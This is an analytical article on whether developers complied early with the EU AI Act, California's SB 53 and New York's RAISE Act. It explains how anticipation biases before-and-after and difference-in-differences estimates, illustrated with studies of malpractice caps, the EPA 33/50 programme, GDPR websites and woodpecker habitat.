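# Anticipatory compliance with pending AI laws, and which rule caused which change

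## The laws, the pledges and the dates that matter

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York each adopted rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The EU's rules are in the AI Act, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. California's law is SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act. All of them address severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Each was public for months or longer before it took effect, as a draft, a bill or a signed law with a later start date, so developers could read it and prepare.

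Anticipatory compliance means changing a practice in order to fit a rule before the rule becomes legally binding. A developer that publishes a safety policy in November because a law will require one in January is complying early, but a developer that publishes the same policy because its customers want one is not. Lawmakers sometimes encourage early compliance. For example, Recital 178 of the AI Act, which accompanies the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), encourages providers of "high-risk" AI systems to start complying during the transitional period. The high-risk category is separate from general-purpose models.

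Voluntary pledges and codification can both look like anticipatory compliance from outside. A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a developer that no law required when the developer made it. Codification is the reverse of anticipation, because lawmakers write into law what developers already do.

To judge whether a law works, one has to know which of these happened. If developers would have published their safety policies anyway, the law that required publication deserves little credit. If they published early because they saw the requirement coming, the law changed their behavior before it took effect. Other governments need the same answer before they adopt something similar, as Illinois has with SB 315, a close relative of California's SB 53 that adds yearly outside audits. The answer also matters for repeal, which is a live question in the United States. SB 53 states that it yields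 to any federal law that preempts it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) describes New York's act as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single federal one. If Congress did override the states, the loss would be whatever developers do only because a state requires it.

### Frameworks and system cards

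Much of the public evidence is in frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It typically describes which capabilities would be dangerous, how the developer will test for them and which safeguards it will apply if a model has them. A system card, also called a model card, is released with a particular model and shows how the developer applied the framework to it, including the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place.

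California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the bill's findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. By the legislature's account, SB 53 partly codifies existing practice, so the existence of a framework in 2026 is weak evidence of the law's effect. A change in a framework's contents is better evidence, if someone can tie it to a particular duty in the law.

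### Who must do what

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, run evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can also designate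 models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue for an exemption.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. A signatory is a developer that has signed all or part of the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the Code's safety and security chapter in a comparison with the American state laws. Under that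 chapter, a signatory writes a safety and security framework and sends it to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before placing a systemic-risk model on the market, it also submits a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It normally brings in independent outside evaluators, and it reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

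SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its fullest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included. Such a company must publish a framework on ten topics and then comply with it. The topics include:

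- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- the use of third-party assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)
- risks from the company's own internal use of its models

The company must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, which may be part of a system card. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

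New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and every new frontier model needs a transparency report. According to Wiley, the Act differs mainly by setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, requiring a disclosure statement that names the large developer's owners, and creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. METR says New York expects more detail in the framework than California does.

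A distinguishing provision is a duty that appears in one rule and in no other rule or pledge of the time, so a matching change in practice suggests that the rule caused it. Harmful manipulation is a candidate because the Code lists it as a systemic risk, while the two state laws limit "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and that involve weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model's escape from control. It would not qualify if developers were already testing for manipulation under their own pledges. New York's 72-hour deadline differs from California's 15 days but no longer qualifies, because Illinois has since adopted it too.

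The American and EU rules overlap much more than they differ. Any model above the American threshold is also above the EU's, which is ten times lower, so a big American developer that sells in Europe will usually be subject to both sets of rules. They also differ in what developers must make public. SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework and the transparency report on a public website. Under the Code, signatories give the AI Office the full documents and must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A developer could therefore change a good deal to meet EU requirements without leaving much public evidence of it.

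### The dates

A law's effective date is the day its duties become binding. Its enforcement date, which may be later, is the day from which an authority can investigate or issue fines. The table lists both dates and the stages that came before them.

| Stage | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) and Code of Practice | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft or introduction | Code: three drafts before July 2025 | 7 January 2025 | Before June 2025 |
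| Passage | Act: adopted 13 June 2024, in force 1 August 2024 | 13 September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Signature or final text | Code: final text 10 July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 |
| Effective date | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before that day, 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement date | 2 August 2026 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026; no later date in the statute | 1 January 2027; no separate later date known |

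Two articles of the Act set the EU dates, and EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces both from the official consolidated text. Under Article 113, the chapter on general-purpose models applies from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, on fines for their providers, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A company can therefore have different compliance dates for a model it released in July 2025 and one it released that September. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

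LegiScan's *CA SB53* records the California Assembly's vote on 12 September 2025 and the Senate's agreement to the amended bill a day later. The signature date appears on the official text and in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The statute contains no starting date for developers' duties, but METR and the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) both give 1 January 2026. The review also lists provisions that take effect in 2027, but these require reports from state bodies and add no duties for developers. New York's dates before 2027 come from Wiley's chronology, not the statute, and METR gives the same effective date.

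Europe is the only place in the table where enforcement starts a year after the duties take effect. The European Commission promised that during that year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. A change that a signatory made in March 2026, for example, does not count as anticipatory compliance with the AI Act, because the Act's duties already applied to its new models. But a researcher studying the effect of penalties would still classify the change as anticipatory, because it came before any fine was possible.

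Under Article 56 of the Act (Council of the European Union, 2024), codes of practice were due nine months after the Act entered into force, or about the start of May 2025. If no code was final after twelve months, the Commission could impose common rules instead. Developers following the drafts that spring therefore had reason to expect detailed requirements whether or not the drafting succeeded. The final text of the Code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

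A researcher making a before-and-after comparison could therefore end the "before" period at several dates. For SB 53, it could end when Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, at the final vote, at the signature or on the effective date, and almost a year separates the first of these from the last. LegiScan also shows seven rounds of amendment to the bill between 27 February and 5 September 2025, so a developer that prepared in the spring was working from a version that never became law. New York's text remained unsettled for even longer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated changes with lawmakers, who introduced an amending bill on 6 January 2026 and completed its passage on 11 March. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million entered the act only with that amendment, so a company that prepared earlier could have been wrong about whom the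 act would cover.

The periods also overlap. Suppose a developer publishes a revised framework in October 2025. By then the AI Act's duties have applied to new models for two months, though the Commission cannot yet fine anyone. California's governor has signed SB 53, which takes effect within three months. New York's legislature has passed the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul has not yet acted on it. The revision's date alone cannot show whether the developer was complying with EU law, complying early with California's or New York's, doing some mixture of these, or making a change it had planned regardless.

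Choosing an earlier baseline helps only to a limited extent. The AI Act had been in force for five months on the day before Wiener introduced SB 53. A baseline before August 2024 would avoid that overlap, but it would fall in or near the legislative session in which California considered SB 1047, the broader bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

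## Why comparing practice before and after a law goes wrong

A law's effect is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without the law. Nobody can observe the second part, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. The crudest way is to assume that practice would not have changed. If three developers published a safety framework before a law and nine did afterwards, a researcher who made this assumption would attribute all six additions to the law. Assuming no change is a poor choice in an industry where companies were already making voluntary pledges.

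The usual improvement is difference-in-differences, which adds a comparison group of developers that the law doesn't cover. The researcher subtracts the change among uncovered developers from the change among covered ones over the same period. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, describe it as one of the most popular designs for evaluating policies. The two groups can start from different levels, but the method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount.

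A before-and-after comparison also requires that the covered developers had not yet reacted to the law when the "before" measurement was taken. Abbring and Van Den Berg (2003), in *The Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models*, defined this condition as "no anticipation of treatment", where "treatment" means the intervention under study. Their 2002 working paper, *Dynamically Assigned Treatments*, explained more plainly that under this condition, what people do before the treatment doesn't depend on when it will come. Their running example was an unemployed person who may enter a training course. Someone who knows that a course starts next month may stop looking for work until then, so a researcher who uses the month before the course as the baseline is measuring the course against a period that it has already affected.

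Abbring and van den Berg also distinguished anticipation from the effect of knowing that a treatment is possible. A developer that expects some government to regulate AI eventually might tighten its practices early, and so might one that has read SB 53 and knows that it starts on 1 January 2026, but only the second can be preparing for SB 53 in particular.

### An invented example

Suppose a law requires ten developers to publish a safety framework, while ten smaller developers fall outside it. All the numbers here are invented.

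| Developers with a published framework | Before the bill | Eve of the effective date | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (10) | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Covered, had there been no law | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Uncovered (10) | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A year after the law takes effect, nine of the ten covered developers have published, and five of them would have done so without the law. The law's true effect is therefore 40 percentage points, but a researcher sees only the top and bottom rows.

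A researcher who looks only at covered developers and starts just before the law takes effect sees the number that publish rise from eight to nine, and estimates the law's effect at 10 percentage points. Another who starts before the bill sees a rise from three to nine and estimates 60 points. The first estimate omits three developers that published early because of the law, and the second includes two that would have published without it.

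Subtracting the uncovered group's change corrects the estimate measured from before the bill, but not the one measured from the eve of the law. From before the bill, the covered group gained six developers and the uncovered group gained two, and the difference of four gives the right answer, 40 points. By the eve of the law, the uncovered developers had already made their whole change, so there is nothing left to subtract and the estimate stays at 10.

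A little algebra shows why. Write Y for the percentage of covered developers that have published and N for the percentage that would have published without the law. If the uncovered group's change matches the change in N, then with the eve as baseline:

estimate = (Y later − Y eve) − (N later − N eve)

The same four terms in a different order give:

estimate = (Y later − N later) − (Y eve − N eve)

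So the estimate equals the true effect minus the effect already present on the eve of the law, which in the example is 40 − 30 = 10. The more fully developers prepare, the smaller the law's effect appears, and if all of them finish preparing by the eve, the estimate is zero.

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) prove the general version of this result in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*. They point out that the textbook no-anticipation assumption, read literally, only rules out the future changing the past. The real concern is that the decision to adopt a policy changes behavior before the policy is implemented, so they treat the decision and the implementation as two separate causes. Their proof assumes that the decision always leads to the policy, but a bill that passes the legislature can still be vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

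The proof also assumes that the decision affects later behavior only through the policy itself, which matters for interpreting the 10 points. If a court blocked the invented law the day before it took effect, the eight developers with frameworks might well leave them online, since the work is done and taking them down would look bad. In that case, the late baseline correctly shows that the effective date added 10 points, but it measures only what the law added beyond its own announcement. A government deciding whether to pass a similar law would want to know about the 40 points.

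Gong (2021), in *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior*, gives a way to bound this error. He splits the effect of anticipation just before a law comes into force into the share of covered units that anticipate it and the average size of their early reaction. He assumes that the early reaction is no larger than the eventual effect, since people acting on a guess should respond no more strongly than people acting on a known rule. If at most three quarters of the covered developers anticipated the law, and anticipation pushed them in the same direction as the law did, a 10-point estimate is consistent with a true effect of 10 to 40 points. The upper limit rises without bound as the share approaches one. A share close to one is hard to exclude for a bill that anyone could read online for most of a year, so the formula wouldn't narrow the range much.

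### Moving the baseline back

The obvious fix is to use an earlier baseline. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes this as "backing up" the analysis until every baseline period is far enough before the policy. Callaway and Sant'Anna formalize this as limited treatment anticipation. The researcher states how many periods before the policy anyone could have reacted, and uses the last period before that as the baseline. With quarterly data and a law that takes effect in the first quarter of 2026, allowing four quarters of anticipation puts the baseline in the last quarter of 2024, which happens to be just before Senator Wiener introduced SB 53. Allowing zero periods is equivalent to the ordinary no-anticipation assumption.

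Allowing for anticipation requires trends to stay parallel for longer. Callaway and Sant'Anna note that each extra period of anticipation allowed makes the parallel-trends assumption more demanding. This is a serious problem when studying AI developers, because the laws overlap and a longer comparison takes in more of them.

It is also hard to find developers whose practice shows what covered developers would have done without the law. SB 53's thresholds mean that the developers it doesn't cover are smaller. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) argue that any study comparing changes in two groups should explain why the groups started at different levels and why the reason wouldn't also affect their trends. Here size probably would affect the trends, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue has more staff to write frameworks and more large customers asking for them.

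Uncovered developers also watch the covered ones. Suppose two more uncovered developers publish because customers have come to expect what the big companies provide, so that seven in the group end up publishing instead of five. The number publishing has then grown by four since before the bill, and the early-baseline estimate falls from 40 points to 20. The estimate halves even though the law's influence has grown, since the law still led four covered developers to publish and has now indirectly led two uncovered ones to do the same. If those two published after the effective date, the late-baseline estimate is −10 points, as though the law had discouraged publication.

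Some uncovered developers may also react early because they expect the law to cover them soon. A fast-growing company with $400 million in revenue, for example, could expect to cross California's threshold within a year. Gong finds that when both groups react early, it is generally unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Why developers move early, and why some don't

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, consider anticipation a reasonable explanation when people look ahead, have information about the coming policy and benefit from acting before it arrives. Developers of frontier models plausibly meet all three conditions.

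The most practical reason for complying early is that preparation takes time. A company can draft a framework in a few weeks but may need much longer to hire evaluators, contract with outside assessors or tighten access to unreleased model weights. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about three months before it took effect, so a developer that needed nine months to prepare would have had to start in the spring, when the bill could still have failed.

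Whether to start this early depends on how likely the bill is to pass and how much a late change would cost. Suppose that orderly preparation costs $1 million and a last-minute scramble costs $4 million. A developer that waits pays the $4 million only if the bill becomes law, so it should prepare early if it thinks the chance of passage is above one in four. Even an unlikely bill can be worth preparing for if the work is useful anyway, perhaps because the AI Act requires something similar. Early preparation is less worthwhile if the bill's text is unstable, as SB 53's was, because a developer that prepares for an early version may have to pay twice.

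This reasoning also suggests that developers won't all change their practices on the same day. A bill becomes more likely to take effect as it clears committees, passes both houses and is signed, and companies with long lead times or cautious lawyers will act at an earlier step than others. A single "announcement date" is therefore a simplification. Researchers who treat the announcement as the policy, which Piccininni and colleagues describe as a common workaround, still have to choose which announcement to use.

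A developer may also act early to influence the legislature. If companies already publish frameworks, lawmakers may decide that a law is unnecessary, or they may write one that fits those frameworks. If they pass no law, there is no effective date for a before-and-after comparison, even though the threat of a law changed what companies did. A developer's pledge to publish a framework is then legally voluntary, but its timing alone can't show whether the developer would have made it without a pending bill.

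People who anticipate a law can also act against its purpose. Malani and Reif cite a study by Lueck and Michael in which landowners killed endangered species on their land before a law could forbid development there. AI laws create milder incentives of this kind. The AI Act allows extra time for models already on the market, so a developer with a model nearly ready in July 2025 had a reason to release it before 2 August. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, which gave developers a similar reason to release in December 2025 rather than January 2026. These incentives are not evidence that any developer acted on them, since competition alone can explain most release dates.

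A pending law can also delay a practice. A developer that was about to publish a framework might wait until the legislature settles what a framework must contain. If that had happened in the invented example, perhaps only four covered developers would have published by the eve, one fewer than without any law. The effect on the eve would then be −10 points. The late baseline subtracts that effect from the true 40 points, so it would give an estimate of 50. Gong examines a case of this kind, an early-retirement scheme for teachers in Illinois. Teachers who expected to leave may have put in less effort beforehand, which would lower their pupils' grades in the baseline year and make later grades look better by comparison. He calculates that, in the worst case, the standard method overstates the scheme's effect on grades by 30 percent.

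### When the law follows the practice

Suppose instead that the invented law codifies existing practice. Nine of the ten covered developers had published frameworks before anyone drafted the bill, because customers wanted them or the companies had promised them. Lawmakers approve of the frameworks and make them compulsory. A year later, nine developers still publish them. Every baseline gives an effect of zero, and so does difference-in-differences if the uncovered developers haven't changed either.

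The estimate of zero effect on how many developers have a framework is correct if the nine would have kept publishing without the requirement. But a law can also prevent a decline. Without the law, competition might have led three of the nine to drop their frameworks that year. The law's true effect would then be 30 points, but the before-and-after comparison would still show zero. A group not covered by the law would reveal the effect if its count fell from nine to six. Without such a group, the researcher can't tell whether the law prevented a decline or had no effect.

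A baseline measured just before a law takes effect can't distinguish a law that codified existing practice from one that companies had fully complied with in advance. If nine developers follow a practice at that point and nine follow it a year later, the law may have copied an old habit, or six of the nine may have rushed to comply in the preceding months. Earlier data would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't show whether the old habit was itself a response to an earlier bill. In 2025, California's legislature described developers' frameworks as existing industry practice, but those frameworks had developed partly while the state was debating SB 1047. Calling SB 53 a codification of them leaves open how much that debate had contributed.

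Codification also distorts comparisons between whole laws. Legislators find it easier to pass duties that companies already meet, so a statute tends to contain many of them. Averaging the measured effect over every duty in SB 53 mixes publishing frameworks, which the main developers had already begun to do, with duties such as sending summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which no developer had an obvious reason to do before the state required it. The average would look small even if the new duties had changed a great deal.

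### A trend before the law has two explanations

In the invented example, covered developers gained five frameworks before the law took effect, while uncovered developers gained two. The explanation so far has been anticipation, but the large developers may have published more for their own reasons, and their example may have persuaded lawmakers that a requirement was workable. Economists call this reverse causation. A frightening incident could also have pushed companies and lawmakers to act in the same months. Economists group both possibilities under endogeneity.

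Malani and Reif argue that researchers who see such a trend usually diagnose endogeneity without seriously considering anticipation, and that the choice between the two greatly affects the results. In their study of malpractice reform, it changed the estimated effect by about a factor of two. The choice also matters in the invented figures. If anticipation explains the covered group's lead, only five covered developers would have published without the law, so the early baseline is right and the law's effect is 40 points. If the large developers were moving anyway, eight would have published without it, so the late baseline is right and the effect is 10 points. All six observed numbers are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

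Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, puts both possibilities into one equation:

true effect = estimate + anticipation effect − difference in trends

The estimate uses the period just before the law takes effect as its baseline. The anticipation effect is the change the coming law had already caused by then. The difference in trends is how much faster the covered group would have changed than the uncovered group afterwards if there had been no law. She shows that the data are compatible with any true effect unless the researcher sets limits on these two terms.

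She suggests asking how wrong the assumptions would have to be before a conclusion fails. For example, the conclusion might be that the invented law had some positive effect. If two of the covered developers published early because of the law, the anticipation effect is 20 points, and adding the late-baseline estimate of 10 gives 30. The conclusion then holds unless, without any law, covered developers would have outpaced uncovered ones by 30 points or more in the year after the effective date. Readers can judge whether a gap that large is believable. This result is more modest than a single number, but it doesn't depend on knowing exactly why each company published when it did.

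Checking whether the two groups moved together before the law is of limited help. Kahn-Lang and Lang call parallel movement beforehand suggestive, but neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel movement afterwards. It doesn't rule out anticipation either. Malani and Reif describe two states whose doctors have the same expectations about a coming reform, which only one state ends up adopting. Doctors in both states react early and in the same way, so the trends look perfectly parallel. Statistical tests can also miss diverging trends. In simulations modelled on papers in leading economics journals, Roth found that a divergence such a test would catch only half the time could still badly distort the results. In the most extreme case, the bias was larger than the estimated effect. The papers behind these simulations had far more data than a dozen AI developers can supply.

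Researchers can also study how developers react to news about a law. A signature or a veto changes what developers expect without immediately changing what they must do, so a burst of new frameworks straight after a signature would point to anticipation. Malani and Reif caution that such evidence shows that expectations matter but not how much, unless the researcher also knows what people expected beforehand. Suppose that developers had thought the invented law 80 percent likely to pass, and that they respond in proportion to the odds. The signature would then account for only a fifth of the 30-point effect on the eve of the law taking effect, or 6 points. Most of the reaction would already have happened, spread over months with no single event to mark it. To find it, researchers would need process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from documents and testimony about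 why a company acted when it did.

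## Where anticipation of a rule has been measured

Researchers outside AI have sometimes had enough data to estimate how much people changed their behavior in anticipation of a rule. They have studied doctors, chemical companies, websites and pine forest owners, and one group ran an experiment on managers' reactions to proposed AI regulation. Some of the results are much firmer than others.

### Doctors and caps on damages

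In their malpractice study, Malani and Reif examined caps on punitive damages, the extra sums that American courts award to punish outrageous misconduct. A cap makes practising medicine in a state less risky, so it may attract doctors. Nineteen states adopted caps between 1980 and 2001, some in the mid-1980s and others a decade later. Malani and Reif used annual counts of doctors in ten high-risk specialties, such as obstetrics and neurosurgery. For the five years before each adoption and the four years after, they compared the change in supply with the change in states that adopted no cap. The number of doctors had started to rise well before the states adopted the caps.

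They had several reasons to suspect anticipation. Most of the caps applied to every industry and were prompted by events outside medicine, including a 1994 case in which a jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages to a woman who had spilled hot McDonald's coffee on herself. States that cap damages to help doctors usually do so because doctors are leaving, but in these states the number of doctors was rising. Doctors could also have expected the caps. In Pennsylvania, the two largest newspapers published 84 articles mentioning "tort reform" in the four years before the state adopted its cap in January 1997. The Pennsylvania evidence is weaker than it looks, because the state aimed its cap at malpractice and the preferred estimates exclude it for that reason.

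Nobody had recorded what doctors expected, so the authors had to model it. In the simplest model, doctors respond only once a cap is in force. A second model lets them respond up to four years early, but treats them as having known exactly when their state would act. In the third, doctors look ahead indefinitely and give less weight to a cap the further off it is:

effect on supply = β × (cap this year) + βθ × (cap expected next year) + βθ² × (cap expected the year after) + …

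β is the effect of having the cap for one year, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less each later year counts. If the cap is permanent and doctors foresee it, the terms add up to β/(1 − θ). One version of the estimate put β at 0.7 percent and θ at 0.735, which gives a full effect of about 2.6 percent. In the year before adoption, only the first term, β, is missing, so the effect was already about 1.9 percent.

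| Model | Effect once the cap is in force | Effect one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| No anticipation | 1.1% | assumed to be zero |
| Up to four years of anticipation | 1.5% | 0.4%, not significant |
| Fading anticipation, using later years' supply | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| The same, using a single later year | 2.2–2.6% | 1.4–1.9% |
| Fading anticipation, using earlier years' supply | 0.3%, not significant | 0.1%, not significant |

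The last three rows differ in which years' supply the authors used as a stand-in for next year's supply. The third model includes next year's supply as an explanatory variable, and a plain regression would confuse its influence with random shocks. A stand-in used to avoid this problem is called an instrument. Using later years as the instrument gave a clear effect, while using earlier years gave almost none. The authors argue that later years are generally the more robust choice, but a reader who disagreed would conclude that there was little anticipation.

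Counting anticipation therefore roughly doubled the estimate, but the estimates are so uncertain that no two models differ by a statistically significant amount. Allowing each state its own underlying trend made a bigger difference, cutting the no-anticipation estimate for the full set of states from 4.5 percent to 0.6 percent. By its own account, the paper also has no clean test for telling anticipation from endogeneity.

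A later study of a different kind of cap, *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016), gives some reason for caution. It examined nine states that limited non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, between 2002 and 2005, and found no evidence that the total number of doctors treating patients rose. If caps don't attract doctors once they are in force, it seems less likely that the prospect of a cap does.

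### Chemical companies and the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which invited manufacturers to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals voluntarily. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, published in *Resources*, gives the targets as reductions of 33 percent from 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Cuts that companies had made between 1988 and the programme's launch therefore counted towards the targets.

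Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical firms had strong incentives to join the programme, including public recognition and the chance of avoiding the costs of liability and mandatory regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the EPA's statement that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that firms would get neither relief from enforcement for joining nor extra scrutiny for staying out. After correcting statistically for likely differences between firms that volunteer and those that don't, Khanna and Damon still found that participants reduced their toxic releases by more than non-participants did, and they credited the programme.

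Vidovic and Khanna (2007) reached the opposite conclusion in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, using a sample of manufacturers from 19 industry groups. They wrote that the programme may have attracted some of the most polluting firms, but that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 came from a trend independent of the programme.

Both sides agree that emissions fell, but they differ over what participants would have done without the programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that future participants had been cutting releases by 8 percent a year since 1988 and other firms by 3 percent. If both trends continue after 1991, participants keep cutting five percentage points more each year. A researcher who only compares the two groups would attribute that gap to the pledge, while one who first allows for the earlier trends would find no effect. Correcting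 for which firms join solves this only if it accounts for why some were already cutting faster. The choice of sample also matters, because a real effect in the chemical industry could disappear in an average over 19 groups.

Later work did not settle which paper was right. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) again found that participants cut releases significantly faster, but the effect was weaker when the analysis recorded participation by firm. A company can sign a pledge and then change only some of its plants, so a record of which companies signed is an imprecise measure. Mandatory changes also took place in the same years. The abstract of a National Science Foundation grant for research on voluntary programmes describes the need to separate the programmes' effects from those of compulsory phase-outs of some chemicals and changes in reporting requirements.

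Both main papers estimate the effect of joining, not the effect of expecting a rule. If the EPA had made cuts mandatory, the requirement would presumably have covered participants and non-participants alike, so both would have had a reason to start early. Comparing the two groups removes that shared response from the estimate. Some of the "independent trend" could even have been anticipation of mandatory rules, and the comparison would not show it. The same problem arises when an AI developer makes a voluntary pledge while a bill is pending.

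Vidovic and Khanna (2011) at least had good emissions data. They used figures that facilities had to report by law to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, because earlier research had found a strategic bias in voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions. The figures covered plants whether or not their owners had joined.

### Websites and the GDPR

The clearest record of timing comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law adopted in spring 2016 and enforceable from 25 May 2018. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) covers the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 member states, a total of 6,759 sites after removing duplicates. The researchers scanned the sites twelve times in 2018, including three times in May. They used software to look for privacy policies, and people checked the sites where it failed.

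| Share of websites with | January 2018 | Just after 25 May | Further rise, June to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% | 0.9 points |
| A cookie consent notice | 46.1% | 62.1% | 1.1 points |

A researcher who measured from the end of May would have attributed an increase of about one percentage point on each measure to the GDPR. Measuring from January gives increases of 4.9 points for privacy policies and 16 points for cookie notices. Using the later baseline would be the same error as in the invented example.

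Websites had two years to prepare, but half of them updated their privacy policies in the last month. More than 60 percent had made no change in 2016 or 2017, and 118 sites that had last updated their policies in early 2016 did not update them again until the weeks after the deadline. If the doctors in the malpractice study acted in anticipation at all, they did so years ahead. The difference makes sense because a doctor who settles in a state may stay for decades, while a company can rewrite a privacy policy in a few weeks.

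The content of the policies helps connect the changes to the GDPR. The share of policies that mentioned "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing data, rose from 7 percent in January to 19.2 percent in May. Mentions of "data portability" also increased. The GDPR introduced the right to data portability, so a website that began to mention it that spring was almost certainly responding to the law.

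Websites changed their practices much less than their disclosures. Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in the use of tracking services, and the average number of third-party cookies stayed at about 5.4 per site. Only 37 sites began to wait for explicit consent before tracking visitors. Counting only privacy policies would have overstated the law's effect on how websites handled data. Counting published safety frameworks could similarly overstate the effect of AI laws on what developers do.

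The scans also recorded a rise in default encryption that was mostly unrelated to the GDPR. The share of sites that sent visitors to an encrypted connection by default rose from 59.9 percent in December 2017 to 80.2 percent in November 2018. The average increase was 1.9 percentage points a month, but the share rose 3.9 points between early May and June. The paper describes this as activity around the deadline on top of an existing trend. With only one scan before the deadline and one after, the whole rise could have been mistaken for an effect of the law.

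The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR covers any website that offers its services in Europe, including foreign ones, so every site in the sample had a reason to comply. The researchers infer the law's influence from the timing and wording of the changes. Their evidence for the period before 2018 comes from copies in the Internet Archive, which held an average of only 2,187 of the policies per month. The popularity rankings were also unstable. A country's January and May lists had an average of 387 of 500 sites in common, so the researchers used only sites on the January list for the before-and-after comparison.

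### Landowners and woodpeckers

Anticipation can also defeat a rule's purpose. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) found that landowners in North Carolina cut down pine trees before red-cockaded woodpeckers could move in. This was legal, unlike the killing of animals that Malani and Reif mention.

The Endangered Species Act forbids damage to an endangered animal's habitat, but only if the animal lives there. Red-cockaded woodpeckers nest in old pines, which are also the most valuable for timber. Under federal guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the lost timber income ran from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. An owner whose land had no woodpeckers yet could avoid all this by cutting early. In the authors' model, doing so pays when:

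chance of restrictions × loss from restrictions > cost of cutting early

For example, if restrictions would cost an owner $100,000 and cutting early loses $10,000 of future growth, the owner is better off cutting early once the chance of restrictions exceeds one in ten. Restrictions are more likely for owners close to existing colonies, so the model predicts that they will cut more often and cut younger trees.

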